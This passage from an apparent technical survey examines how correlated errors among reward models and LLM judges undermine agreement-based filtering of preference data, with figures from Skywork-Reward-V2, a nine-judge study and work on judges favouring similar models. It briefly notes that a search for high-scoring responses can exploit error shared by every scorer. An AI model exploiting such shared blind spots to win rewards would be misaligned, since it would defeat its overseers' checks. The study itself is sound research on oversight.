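Three scorers with p = 0.75 and a correlation of 0.4 all agree on 66.3% of pairs, whatever the rest of their error pattern. But all three can be wrong on anywhere from 2.5% to 13.75% of pairs, so the precision of the kept pairs can range from 79.2% to 96.2%, and the higher figure is close to the 96.4% of independent scorers. Majority votes have the same problem. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Kaniovski (2010) with showing that groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majority is right.

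The all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, limits the accuracy of any rule that chooses among the models' answers. If the rate is 5%, no vote, weighting or choice of the best model for each question can be right more than 95% of the time. Chen found that 67 language models all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, so the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. This ratio depends heavily on the correlation measure. Chen notes that using the ordinary correlation of right-or-wrong results in the same statistical model would have produced a spurious gap of 32 times.

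Chen attributes the gap to some problems being hard for every model. If every model gets a certain fraction of problems wrong, the all-wrong rate cannot drop below that fraction however many models are added, whereas the statistical model predicts a rate that falls towards zero. In random subsets of the 67 models, there was no gap with two models, and it grew steadily with the size of the subset. The gap would therefore be smaller for a filter with three to nine scorers than with all 67.

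These measurements may not apply directly to preference pairs, because the format of a question had a large effect in Chen's tests. When 18 models answered 79 graduate-level science questions in their own words, all of them failed on ten. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right, probably because some model in a large group will guess correctly. A preference pair offers only two choices, which makes lucky guesses more common. But a scorer that overrates long answers isn't guessing, and Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items that had only three possible answers. Joint failure is also harder to notice when there are two choices, because scorers that all get a preference pair wrong always agree, while models that all fail on an open question may give different wrong answers.

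### Shared and individual error in scores

With numerical scores instead of votes, one can separate the error that all scorers share from the error particular to each one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write scorer j's score for a response, after rescaling, as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

Here q is the true quality of the response, bⱼ is a constant that scorer j adds to its scores for all responses to the same prompt, and eⱼ is the error that varies between responses. This error is eⱼ = g + uⱼ, where g is shared by all scorers and uⱼ is specific to scorer j. Both g and uⱼ average zero over the responses to a prompt, and they are independent of each other.

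Averaging n scores gives

r̄ = q + b̄ + g + ū

where a bar means the average over scorers. The individual errors partly cancel in ū, but g is still there in full. The variance of the panel's average error is therefore

Var(g) + Var(u)/n

More scorers shrink only the part after the plus sign.

To measure disagreement, subtract the average from each score:

rⱼ − r̄ = (bⱼ − b̄) + (uⱼ − ū)

The shared error has disappeared, along with the true quality. If the scorers also have the same constant for each prompt, the average squared disagreement is expected to be

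Var(u) × (n − 1)/n

Disagreement thus reflects individual error alone. A panel can agree closely and have a large average error, or disagree a lot and have a small one. Take two panels of three scorers in which every scorer has a total error variance of 1.0:

| | Shared part | Individual part | Disagreement | Variance of average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of similar scorers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
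| Panel of varied scorers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The similar scorers disagree a ninth as much but have more than twice the error variance, so someone choosing between the panels by agreement would choose the worse one.

The constants bⱼ cancel in the margin between two responses, but the shared error generally doesn't, because it can differ between the responses. Suppose a short answer is better than a padded one by 0.5 points, and every scorer gives the padded answer an undeserved bonus of 1.2. If the individual errors of three scorers add +0.1, 0 and −0.1, their margins in favour of the padded answer are +0.8, +0.7 and +0.6. If the pair's label also favours the padded answer, the pair passes a unanimous vote and a mean threshold of 0.5. It still passes that threshold if the developer subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, since the standard deviation is only 0.08. That penalty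 was meant to catch doubtful pairs, but it depends only on the spread of the margins, which the shared bonus doesn't affect.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much error a search for high-scoring responses can exploit. Their more basic result is about whether anyone could detect the shared error from the scores.

### Why agreement cannot measure shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores do not contain enough information to determine its shared error. The proof takes four steps:

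1. Start with any true quality q and errors eⱼ that produce the observed scores.
2. Pick any function h of the prompt and response, such as a bonus for length. It should average zero over the responses to each prompt, so that the errors still do too.
3. Define a new true quality, q + h, and new errors, eⱼ − h, for every scorer.
4. Add them up again. The new score is (q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h), which equals q + bⱼ + eⱼ, the old score.

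Every score is unchanged, and so is anything calculated from the scores, including margins, votes, disagreement and correlations between scores. Only the true quality and the shared error have changed. If h is a length bonus, longer answers are better in one version and the scorers are right to reward them, while in the other version longer answers are no better and every scorer overrates them. Collecting more scores, or adding more scorers with the same bias, doesn't help distinguish the two versions.

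Nor can the votes alone distinguish scorers that err independently from scorers that err together. Three scorers that agree on 66.3% of pairs could be 75% accurate with a shared verdict on 40% of pairs, as above, or they could be independent and 87.1% accurate, since 0.871³ + 0.129³ is also 66.3%. If neither response is favoured by its position, both panels produce the same pattern of votes, but 83.5% of the unanimous labels are correct in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

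The error correlation φ has the same limitation, because calculating it requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. Kohli could do so because 100 people had labelled each item, and Chen because mathematics problems have known answers. The proof leaves two options. One is to assume what form the errors take, which the scores alone can't confirm. The other is to use an anchor, a measurement of quality from outside the panel, such as a human label or an exact check of the answer. An anchor has errors of its own, and Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single anchor looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, so they propose using two.

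## How often agreed labels match human judgement

"Human judgement" can mean the original annotator's label, the majority view of several new annotators, or the verdict of someone who has checked the facts and run the code. A filter's measured precision depends a good deal on which of these the developer compares it with.

### Whose judgement counts

When a filter is used to check the original labels, those labels can't also serve as the reference for human judgement. A strict filter keeps only the pairs where the agreed label matches the original one, so the measured agreement would always be 100%.

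A single new annotator is a weak reference for judging a filter's labels. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark on rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, 154 pairs had more than one annotator, and independent annotators agreed on only 59.1% of them. The automated judge matched an individual annotator's choice 72.4% of the time, but this doesn't show that the judge is better than people, because its figure excludes ties and the annotators' figure may not. Annotator errors also limit the agreement that even a perfect filter can reach. If an annotator is right on 80% of pairs, a filter whose labels are all correct will match that annotator on only 80%.

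Taking the majority label from several annotators removes many individual mistakes, but not a misreading that most of them share. Careful checking with tools catches more errors, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows how much this changes the labels. Its "gold" labels come from people who follow a written protocol and use search engines and language models to check facts and code. The paper then labels the same pairs in other ways and counts how often those labels match the gold ones.

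| Way of labelling | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Unaided people thus disagreed with the careful verdict on about a fifth of the objective pairs, those with a fairly clear right answer. Scoring 80% against quick human labels is very different from scoring 80% against gold labels.

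### Eight reward models and Anthropic's labels

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had eight public reward models vote on each human label in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and also sorted doubtful labels by cause. A preprint appeared in 2024, and the conference version was published in *Position*.

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Share of pairs |
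|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| One to three | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 37.2% |
| All eight | 37.1% |

On this dataset, "keep if all agree" would retain 37.1% of the pairs and "drop only if all object" would retain 92.9%.

Either some pairs are much harder than others or the eight models share errors, and probably both are true. If every label were simply right or wrong, and the models erred independently with the same accuracy on every pair, the shares of pairs where all or none of them agree with the label would imply that about 16% of labels are wrong and each model is 90% accurate. With those numbers, one to three models should agree with the label on only about 9% of pairs, but the real share is twice that.

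The study's eight reward models may well share errors. It calls them "gold", but it chose them for their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, not for having been trained on specially checked labels. They scored between 50.7% and 76.8% on RewardBench's hard chat questions, where guessing gives 50%. Seven of the eight were derived from Llama 3 or Mistral 7B, and six had been trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an LLM.

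Five of the reward models had also been trained on HH-RLHF, so their agreement with an HH label is weak evidence that the label is right. Disagreement from one of them is stronger evidence that something is wrong, which makes this committee better at finding bad labels than at confirming good ones.

The researchers drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups and gave the 160 pairs to three new annotators, who could pick either response or answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Their judgements broadly matched the committee's, and mistakes in the original human labels appeared where the reward models had disagreed with the label. In one example, a user who has already been told about board games asks for other date ideas. The chosen response continues to discuss board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together.

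The study's 64% mislabelling figure covers only pairs whose label no reward model supported and the new annotators also opposed, which is at most 40 pairs. Even if the new annotators had opposed every label in the no-agreement group, plain mislabelling there would account for about 4.5% of the dataset (64% of 7.1%). Averaging the 160 sampled pairs wouldn't give an error rate for HH-RLHF, because the no-agreement group makes up a quarter of the sample but only 7.1% of the data.

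Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, labelling mistakes explained only 2% of the cases. Different thresholds accounted for 37% (two people see the same flaw but differ on how much it matters), different criteria for 29% and subjective requests for 28%. Where they agreed that both responses were bad, 39% of the cases involved harmful advice in both, 36% false or irrelevant content in both, and 25% different criteria. A filter can't fix those labels by flipping them, because if both responses help a burglar, for example, either label is arbitrary.

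A sample of 40 is also too small to show that the unanimous labels are reliable. Even if the new annotators had agreed with all 40 labels that the eight models supported, the true error rate among such labels could still have been 7%.

### Panels of LLM judges

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, ran a similar test with LLM judges on grammar correction. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 which of two corrections of a sentence was better, and kept a pair only if all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 kept and 50 discarded pairs. When the people reached a consensus, their choice matched the judges' verdict on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones.

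Unanimous labels matched human judgement more often than labels on the discarded pairs, which were right not far above half the time. But the sample is tiny. The only fraction of 50 or fewer pairs that rounds to 77.4% is 24 out of 31, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 89%. Three independent judges who were each right just 60% of the time would already reach 77% when unanimous, and decent independent judges would do much better. In Kohli's larger study, nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous items.

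A majority vote may not beat the panel's best member. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking alone matched the experts' majority view 75.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone 73.9%, and the majority vote of all three judges 69.2%. The last figure has a margin of error of 9.4 points, so the vote may not be worse than the best judge, but there is no sign that it is better.

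### How Skywork-Reward-V2 filters 40 million pairs

The largest published test of agreement filtering against human judgement is in *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, a paper from the Chinese company Skywork AI that appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference. The company's researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The researchers wanted to separate the good labels from the bad ones with as little human work as possible.

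In the first stage, people and language models label fewer than a million pairs together. The work starts from 80,000 pairs that Skywork had released earlier and runs through eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. People verify some pairs under the protocol described above. These are the gold pairs.
2. The researchers train a reward model on "silver" pairs, which language models have labelled, and test it on the gold pairs.
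3. They look up new pairs that resemble the gold pairs the reward model found difficult.
4. Several language models label the new pairs. Each sees up to eight similar gold pairs as examples and answers several times, and the researchers merge the answers within each model and then across models.

Step 3 collects the most data where the reward model is weakest. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the human label on a gold pair. If p is 0.5 or less, meaning the model got the pair wrong, the researchers fetch eight similar pairs. Otherwise they fetch 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.

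This stage produces two reward models. The "best" model is the version trained on silver pairs that performed best when tested on gold pairs. The "gold" model is trained only on labels that people have verified.

The second stage needs no more human work. A pair is kept if the gold model agrees with its label and either the best model or the panel of language models does too. About 5 million pairs passed on the consistency checks alone, without new labelling. In the end, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained. An experimental model was also trained on pairs from the other 14 million with their labels flipped, and its average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

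Human labelling was a small part of the work. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, at 10 to 70 cents each.

### The human check on kept and flipped pairs

Two reward models could agree on a wrong label because they share the same errors, so the Skywork researchers asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. The test counted a success when people agreed with a kept pair's original label or a flipped pair's swapped label. The researchers repeated the test with two of the company's older reward models.

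The "if independent" columns in the table below apply the odds rule for independent scorers to the single-model results, and are not from the paper. The calculation needs the share of original labels that were right before filtering. If the filter kept 65% of the pairs and people agreed with the original label on 86% of those and 8% of the rest, that share was about 59%, or odds of 1.42 to 1. Approval by the older Llama model raises the odds to 69:31, a factor of 1.57, and approval by the older Gemma model raises them by a factor of 1.81. If the two approvals were independent, together they would give odds of 1.42 × 1.57 × 1.81, or about 4 to 1, meaning 80% of the approved labels would be right.

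| Models used as the filter | Kept pairs: match with people | If independent | Flipped pairs: match with people | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Llama model | 69% | | 57% | |
| Older Gemma model | 72% | | 61% | |
| Both older models | 71% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Best model | 78% | | 79% | |
| Gold model | 84% | | 88% | |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 93% | 92% | 98% |

Requiring both older models to agree brought no gain over using the Gemma model alone. The 59% is a rough estimate, but the conclusion holds as long as fewer than 69% of the original labels were right, because independent errors would then have pushed the combined figure above 72%.

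One of the two older models has 8 billion parameters and builds on Llama 3.1, and the other has 27 billion and builds on Gemma 2. Both belong to the same 2024 series, which has its own preference dataset, so they very probably learned from the same pairs, although *Skywork-Reward-V2* does not say so outright. That dataset also seeds the new pipeline. A second scorer with a different base model but probably the same training data seems to have added almost nothing.

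Adding the gold model to the best model raised the match with human judgement by 8 points on kept pairs and 13 on flipped ones. Adding the best model to the gold model gained only 2 points on kept pairs and 4 on flipped ones, where errors fell from 12% to 8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a scorer trained on verified human labels rather than from requiring two scorers to agree. As expected, the two models together still match human judgement less often than independent scorers would, because the best model's training labels came from language models that were given gold pairs.

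The paper gives no sample size for this check, which is a serious omission. As few as 60 pairs in each group would be enough to distinguish 71% from 86%, but distinguishing 84% from 86% would take about 2,400 in each. So the difference between the older and newer models is probably real, but the 2-point gain from combining the best and gold models may be noise.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human labels, because the gold model is newer than the two it beat and differs from them in more than the source of its labels. Still, other work also suggests that human labels help. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well models predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of eight judges without special training did worse than one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. Developers can also use few human labels if they choose the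 right pairs to label. *RLTHF* (2025) directs people's corrections to selected pairs and reports label accuracy comparable to full human annotation on HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, with 6–7% of the human effort.

### The pipeline without human guidance

Skywork also trained reward models on the data at each stage and compared their average benchmark scores. These runs used an earlier collection of 16 million pairs. In the version without human guidance, the best model checked each label. Where its preference differed from the label, language models re-labelled the pair without seeing gold examples.

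| Training data | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered, with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered and flipped, with human guidance | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered, without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered and flipped, without human guidance | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

The unguided runs levelled off between 74 and 75, while the full recipe reached 83. About half of that gap comes from flipping. Adding the flipped pairs raised the score in every round with human guidance, by 4 points at the end, but lowered it in seven of the nine measurements without guidance. This fits the human check, where flips based on the older models were right only about 60% of the time, so about 40% of them replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

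The run "without human guidance" still relied on some indirectly, because its best model came from the guided pipeline and had already learned from labels made with human examples. A fully automatic version might have done worse. The second stage was also not run without guidance, so the gap at full scale is unknown.

Smaller tests on the first round suggest that the kind of human work matters as well. Filtering by language models alone raised the benchmark average by 0.1 points, which is as good as nothing, and human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison of labelling methods, the starting model scored 71.0:

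- People who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points.
- People who also saw notes on what a good answer needed added 1.1.
- People who followed the full protocol, with search engines and language models, added 3.2.

Each method used a different subset of the data, and the choice of subset alone produced differences of up to 0.6 points, which is more than the 0.4-point gain from plain human labelling. Human labelling made very little difference unless the labellers had the means to check the answer.

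These results also depend on the judges, which in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models now far behind the frontier. A pool of every language model used, including later ones with web search, averaged 86.0 across seven benchmarks. That was about the same as the reward model trained on the 26 million filtered pairs (85.8) and below the version with flipped pairs (88.6). The pool scored higher than that version on the two benchmarks built around checkable answers (89.6 to 87.2 and 87.8 to 83.4), but lower on one made of real users' preferences (75.7 to 79.8). Stronger judges may need less human help with facts, mathematics and code than with taste.

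### Whether the filter reduces shared bias

The Skywork researchers conclude from the human check that their filter "reduces rather than amplifies systematic biases". The table shows only that the best and gold models together make fewer errors than the older models, as judged by the people who did the checking. It doesn't show what kind of errors remain. If the 14% mismatch on kept pairs holds for the whole collection, about 3.6 million of the 26 million pairs have a label that people would reject. Those could be unrelated mistakes and matters of taste, or nearly all of them could be cases in which both models were misled by the same feature. The researchers give no breakdown by length, style or topic, which would have helped to settle this.

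The human reference labels aren't fully independent of the panel either. While labelling the gold pairs, annotators could consult GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which also helped produce the silver labels. For many objective pairs, a language model had judged each response correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The annotators made the final decision, but if a model's plausible mistake persuaded them, that mistake would appear in the gold labels, the gold model, the silver labels and the best model. The paper does not say whether the people in the later check had the same tools. If they did, the check would have counted some shared errors as successes.

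Better evidence comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard questions compare a response that has better content with one that has a more attractive style. Choosing at random would score 50%. Updated versions of the two older Skywork models scored 49.3% and 42.1%, so both favoured the more attractive style often enough to offset their ability to judge content. This is a plausible reason why requiring them to agree achieved so little. The new 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the 26 million filtered pairs, scored 86.5%.

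The pipeline as a whole probably weakens, but doesn't remove, at least one bias that reward models share. The result varies a lot with the model trained on the data. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.1% on the hard questions, while the smallest Qwen model scored 54.8% after training on the same filtered pairs. The improvement also can't be attributed to the agreement rule in particular, because Skywork did not publish RM-Bench scores for a model trained on pairs filtered by the gold model alone.

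## How strongly automated scorers err together

Skywork gained nothing by requiring two of its older reward models to agree, probably because both were wrong about many of the same pairs. Researchers have several ways to measure how much models' errors overlap, but have applied them mostly to language models that answer test questions or act as judges, and rarely to reward models.

### Measuring the overlap

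Suppose scorers A and B each pick the better response in 1,000 preference pairs, and trustworthy labels show when they are right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 |

Each scorer is right on 900 of the 1,000 pairs. Their raw agreement, the share of pairs on which they pick the same response, is (840 + 40) / 1,000, or 88%. Most of this agreement comes from pairs that both scorers get right. Two scorers with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), and two with 95% accuracy would agree on 90.5%.

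Two weaker scorers, each 70% accurate, might both be right on 600 of 1,000 pairs and both wrong on 200. They would then agree on 80% of pairs, compared with 58% if their errors were independent, so their errors would overlap more than those of A and B. Raw agreement would suggest the opposite, because A and B agree on more pairs.

The phi coefficient corrects for accuracy. It is the error correlation φ from the formula for the effective number of scorers, here for right-or-wrong verdicts. If the scorers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and both are wrong on a share p₁₂ of pairs, then

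φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

For A and B this is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.33, and for the weaker scorers (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.52. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turn the formula around to split joint error into two parts:

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

A and B are both wrong on 4% of pairs. Independent scorers of the same accuracy would both be wrong on 1%, so the other 3 percentage points come from correlation. Phi can't reach 1 when the error rates differ. If one scorer is wrong on 10% of pairs and the other on 5%, phi is only 0.69 even if the first scorer makes every mistake the second one does.

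Error consistency is a related measure. It compares how often two scorers are both right or both wrong with how often independent scorers would be:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For A and B, k is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, the same as phi because their error rates are equal. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it to questions with more than two options. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula for k but changes both inputs. The observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

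a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × (average of 1 / (number of options − 1))

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two different wrong answers therefore count as a disagreement. With two options and plain choices instead of probabilities, CAPA is identical to error consistency.

Another common measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a preference pair this is always 100%, because there is only one wrong response to pick. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes this measure from joint failure, which is how often both models are wrong when at least one is. For A and B, joint failure is 40 out of 160, or 25%, compared with about 5% for independent scorers. An agreement filter depends only on joint failure, so studies that report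 how often wrong answers match are indirect evidence about the filter.

### Wrong answers from more than 350 models

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), mainly reports how often models' wrong answers match. It uses published answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

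| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same, if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rate is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models that rule out the implausible ones will often choose the same wrong answer without having anything else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Tieman and Markou handle it better by comparing how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match.

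Kim and colleagues also looked for what predicts the overlap. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. The regression predicts a rate of about 74% for two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two of average accuracy.

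Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A developer could easily put both on a panel and treat their judgments as independent.

A third dataset is closer to what a reward model does. Twenty models scored 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers scored 450 of the same pairs. The typical correlation between two models' errors (their scores minus the researchers' scores) was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the researchers' scores, because any oddity in them shows up as an error in all twenty models.

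More recent tests give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

### Judges that resemble the model they judge

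Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge gives higher marks to models that make the same mistakes it does. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and had 39 models answer each one both as multiple choice and in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge.

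Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across all judges, the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge had an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this, since good models resemble good judges, but with accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

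Kim and colleagues explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake itself. In their data, judges overrated nearly all models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated those from their own developer the most. The scorers in an agreement filter can therefore share errors with the model that wrote the responses, as well as with each other. If the whole panel shares an error with that model, it will approve the response that contains it.

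### Whether better models err more alike

Replacing a panel's members with stronger models will help less than their accuracy suggests if errors grow more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models with published weights into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and another set of hard questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain it, since harder questions raised similarity only slightly. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern of similarity rising with accuracy in all three of their datasets.

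It is less clear whether the trend on multiple-choice questions holds for preference pairs. Part of the trend may come from better models rejecting the silly options, and a preference pair has none. Chen measured phi among 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Errors among 2026 models therefore still overlap a good deal, but these results cannot establish a trend because earlier studies used different questions and measures.

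### Nine judges worth two votes

The most detailed study of judges is Kohli's, which used a panel of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets, in which every item had been labelled by 100 people. In MNLI, the main dataset, and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. The panel also judged 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

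| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average phi | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote correct | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge correct | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Of the four, RewardBench is the most similar to the task of an agreement filter, and it had the highest correlation. The judges' majority vote was wrong on 73 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was wrong on 45.

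On the main set, the 9.1% error rate on unanimous items amounts to 29 wrong labels.

Many filters use three judges, and three of these nine were equivalent to 1.69 independent judges on average. The three least correlated were equivalent to 1.95, and the five least correlated to 2.17, practically the same as all nine. So the choice of judges matters more than their number, although choosing them well requires labelled data. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely tracked those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points, and dropping any one of five others also raised it slightly.

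Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding random sampling left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Reasoning may instead lead all the judges to interpret "contradiction" more strictly than ordinary people do, since the judges wrongly chose that label in half of the cases where all of them were wrong. Kohli tried step-by-step reasoning only on the main set, so its effect on preference pairs may differ.

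### Judges from different families

Developers often pick judges from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. On Kohli's main set, this made little difference. Average phi was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges, compared with 2.09 for an average set of seven judges.

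This comparison is weak evidence because the panel contained only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. On RewardBench, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was about twice as large, at 0.11. Chen's 15 models also showed a small difference. Phi was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on the easier tests, and 0.40 within and 0.38 across on MMLU-Pro.

Gorbett and colleagues show that a clear drop in correlation between models may do little to reduce how often both accept a false claim. They had 15 models with published weights, from five families, assess whether claims were true. They read each verdict with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation (phi) fell from 0.36 between models of the same family to 0.26 between models of different families, but the share of false claims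 that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, phi fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for joint error explains this. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors. The other half was what chance would produce given each model's error rate, and it was higher for the cross-family pairs because they included some less accurate models. Replacing a scorer with one that is less like the others but also less accurate can therefore fail to improve a filter.

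### Weighting the votes

If some judges are better or less redundant than others, giving them more weight ought to help. Kohli tried three ways of doing this:

- The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without labels.
- Accuracy weighting gives more influence to judges that did better on other labelled items.
- Correlation weighting also uses labels, and gives less influence to judges whose errors duplicate those of others.

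| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weighting | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the plain majority vote and independent judges. Dawid–Skene assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, so it treats judges that make the same mistakes as reliable. Correlation weighting did best on RewardBench, closing 21% of the gap, but on AlphaNLI it did worse than no weighting.

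These results are discouraging, but no weighting could be expected to match independent judges. The best single judge is a fairer comparison, and it beat every method on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. Kohli identified that judge using the same labels that measured its accuracy, which slightly overstates how accurate it is. With 1,000 pairs, though, luck is unlikely to explain its 2.8-point lead over the plain majority on RewardBench. A developer with a few hundred labelled pairs would probably do better to use them to find the best judge than to tune the weights of nine.

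### How far to trust the nine-judge study

Some items are harder than others, and that alone makes errors coincide. Suppose two scorers are 98% accurate on half of the pairs and 60% accurate on the other half, and err independently within each half. The phi correlation between their errors is 0.22 overall, although they share no bias. To control for difficulty, Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the 100 annotators disagreed, and simulated judges that erred independently within each group. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on the main set with three groups, and 13.5% with ten.

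Disagreement among annotators is an imperfect measure of how difficult an item is for models. Annotators may all find a sentence easy that every model gets wrong, and items within one group still vary in difficulty. The true share due to difficulty is therefore probably higher than 13.5%.

But difficulty, in the sense of not knowing the answer, can't explain the unanimous mistakes. If the nine judges had guessed at random among three labels on all 1,000 items, the expected number of items on which they all chose the same wrong label would be about 0.1. They did so on 29 items, so something about those items must have led them to the same wrong answer.

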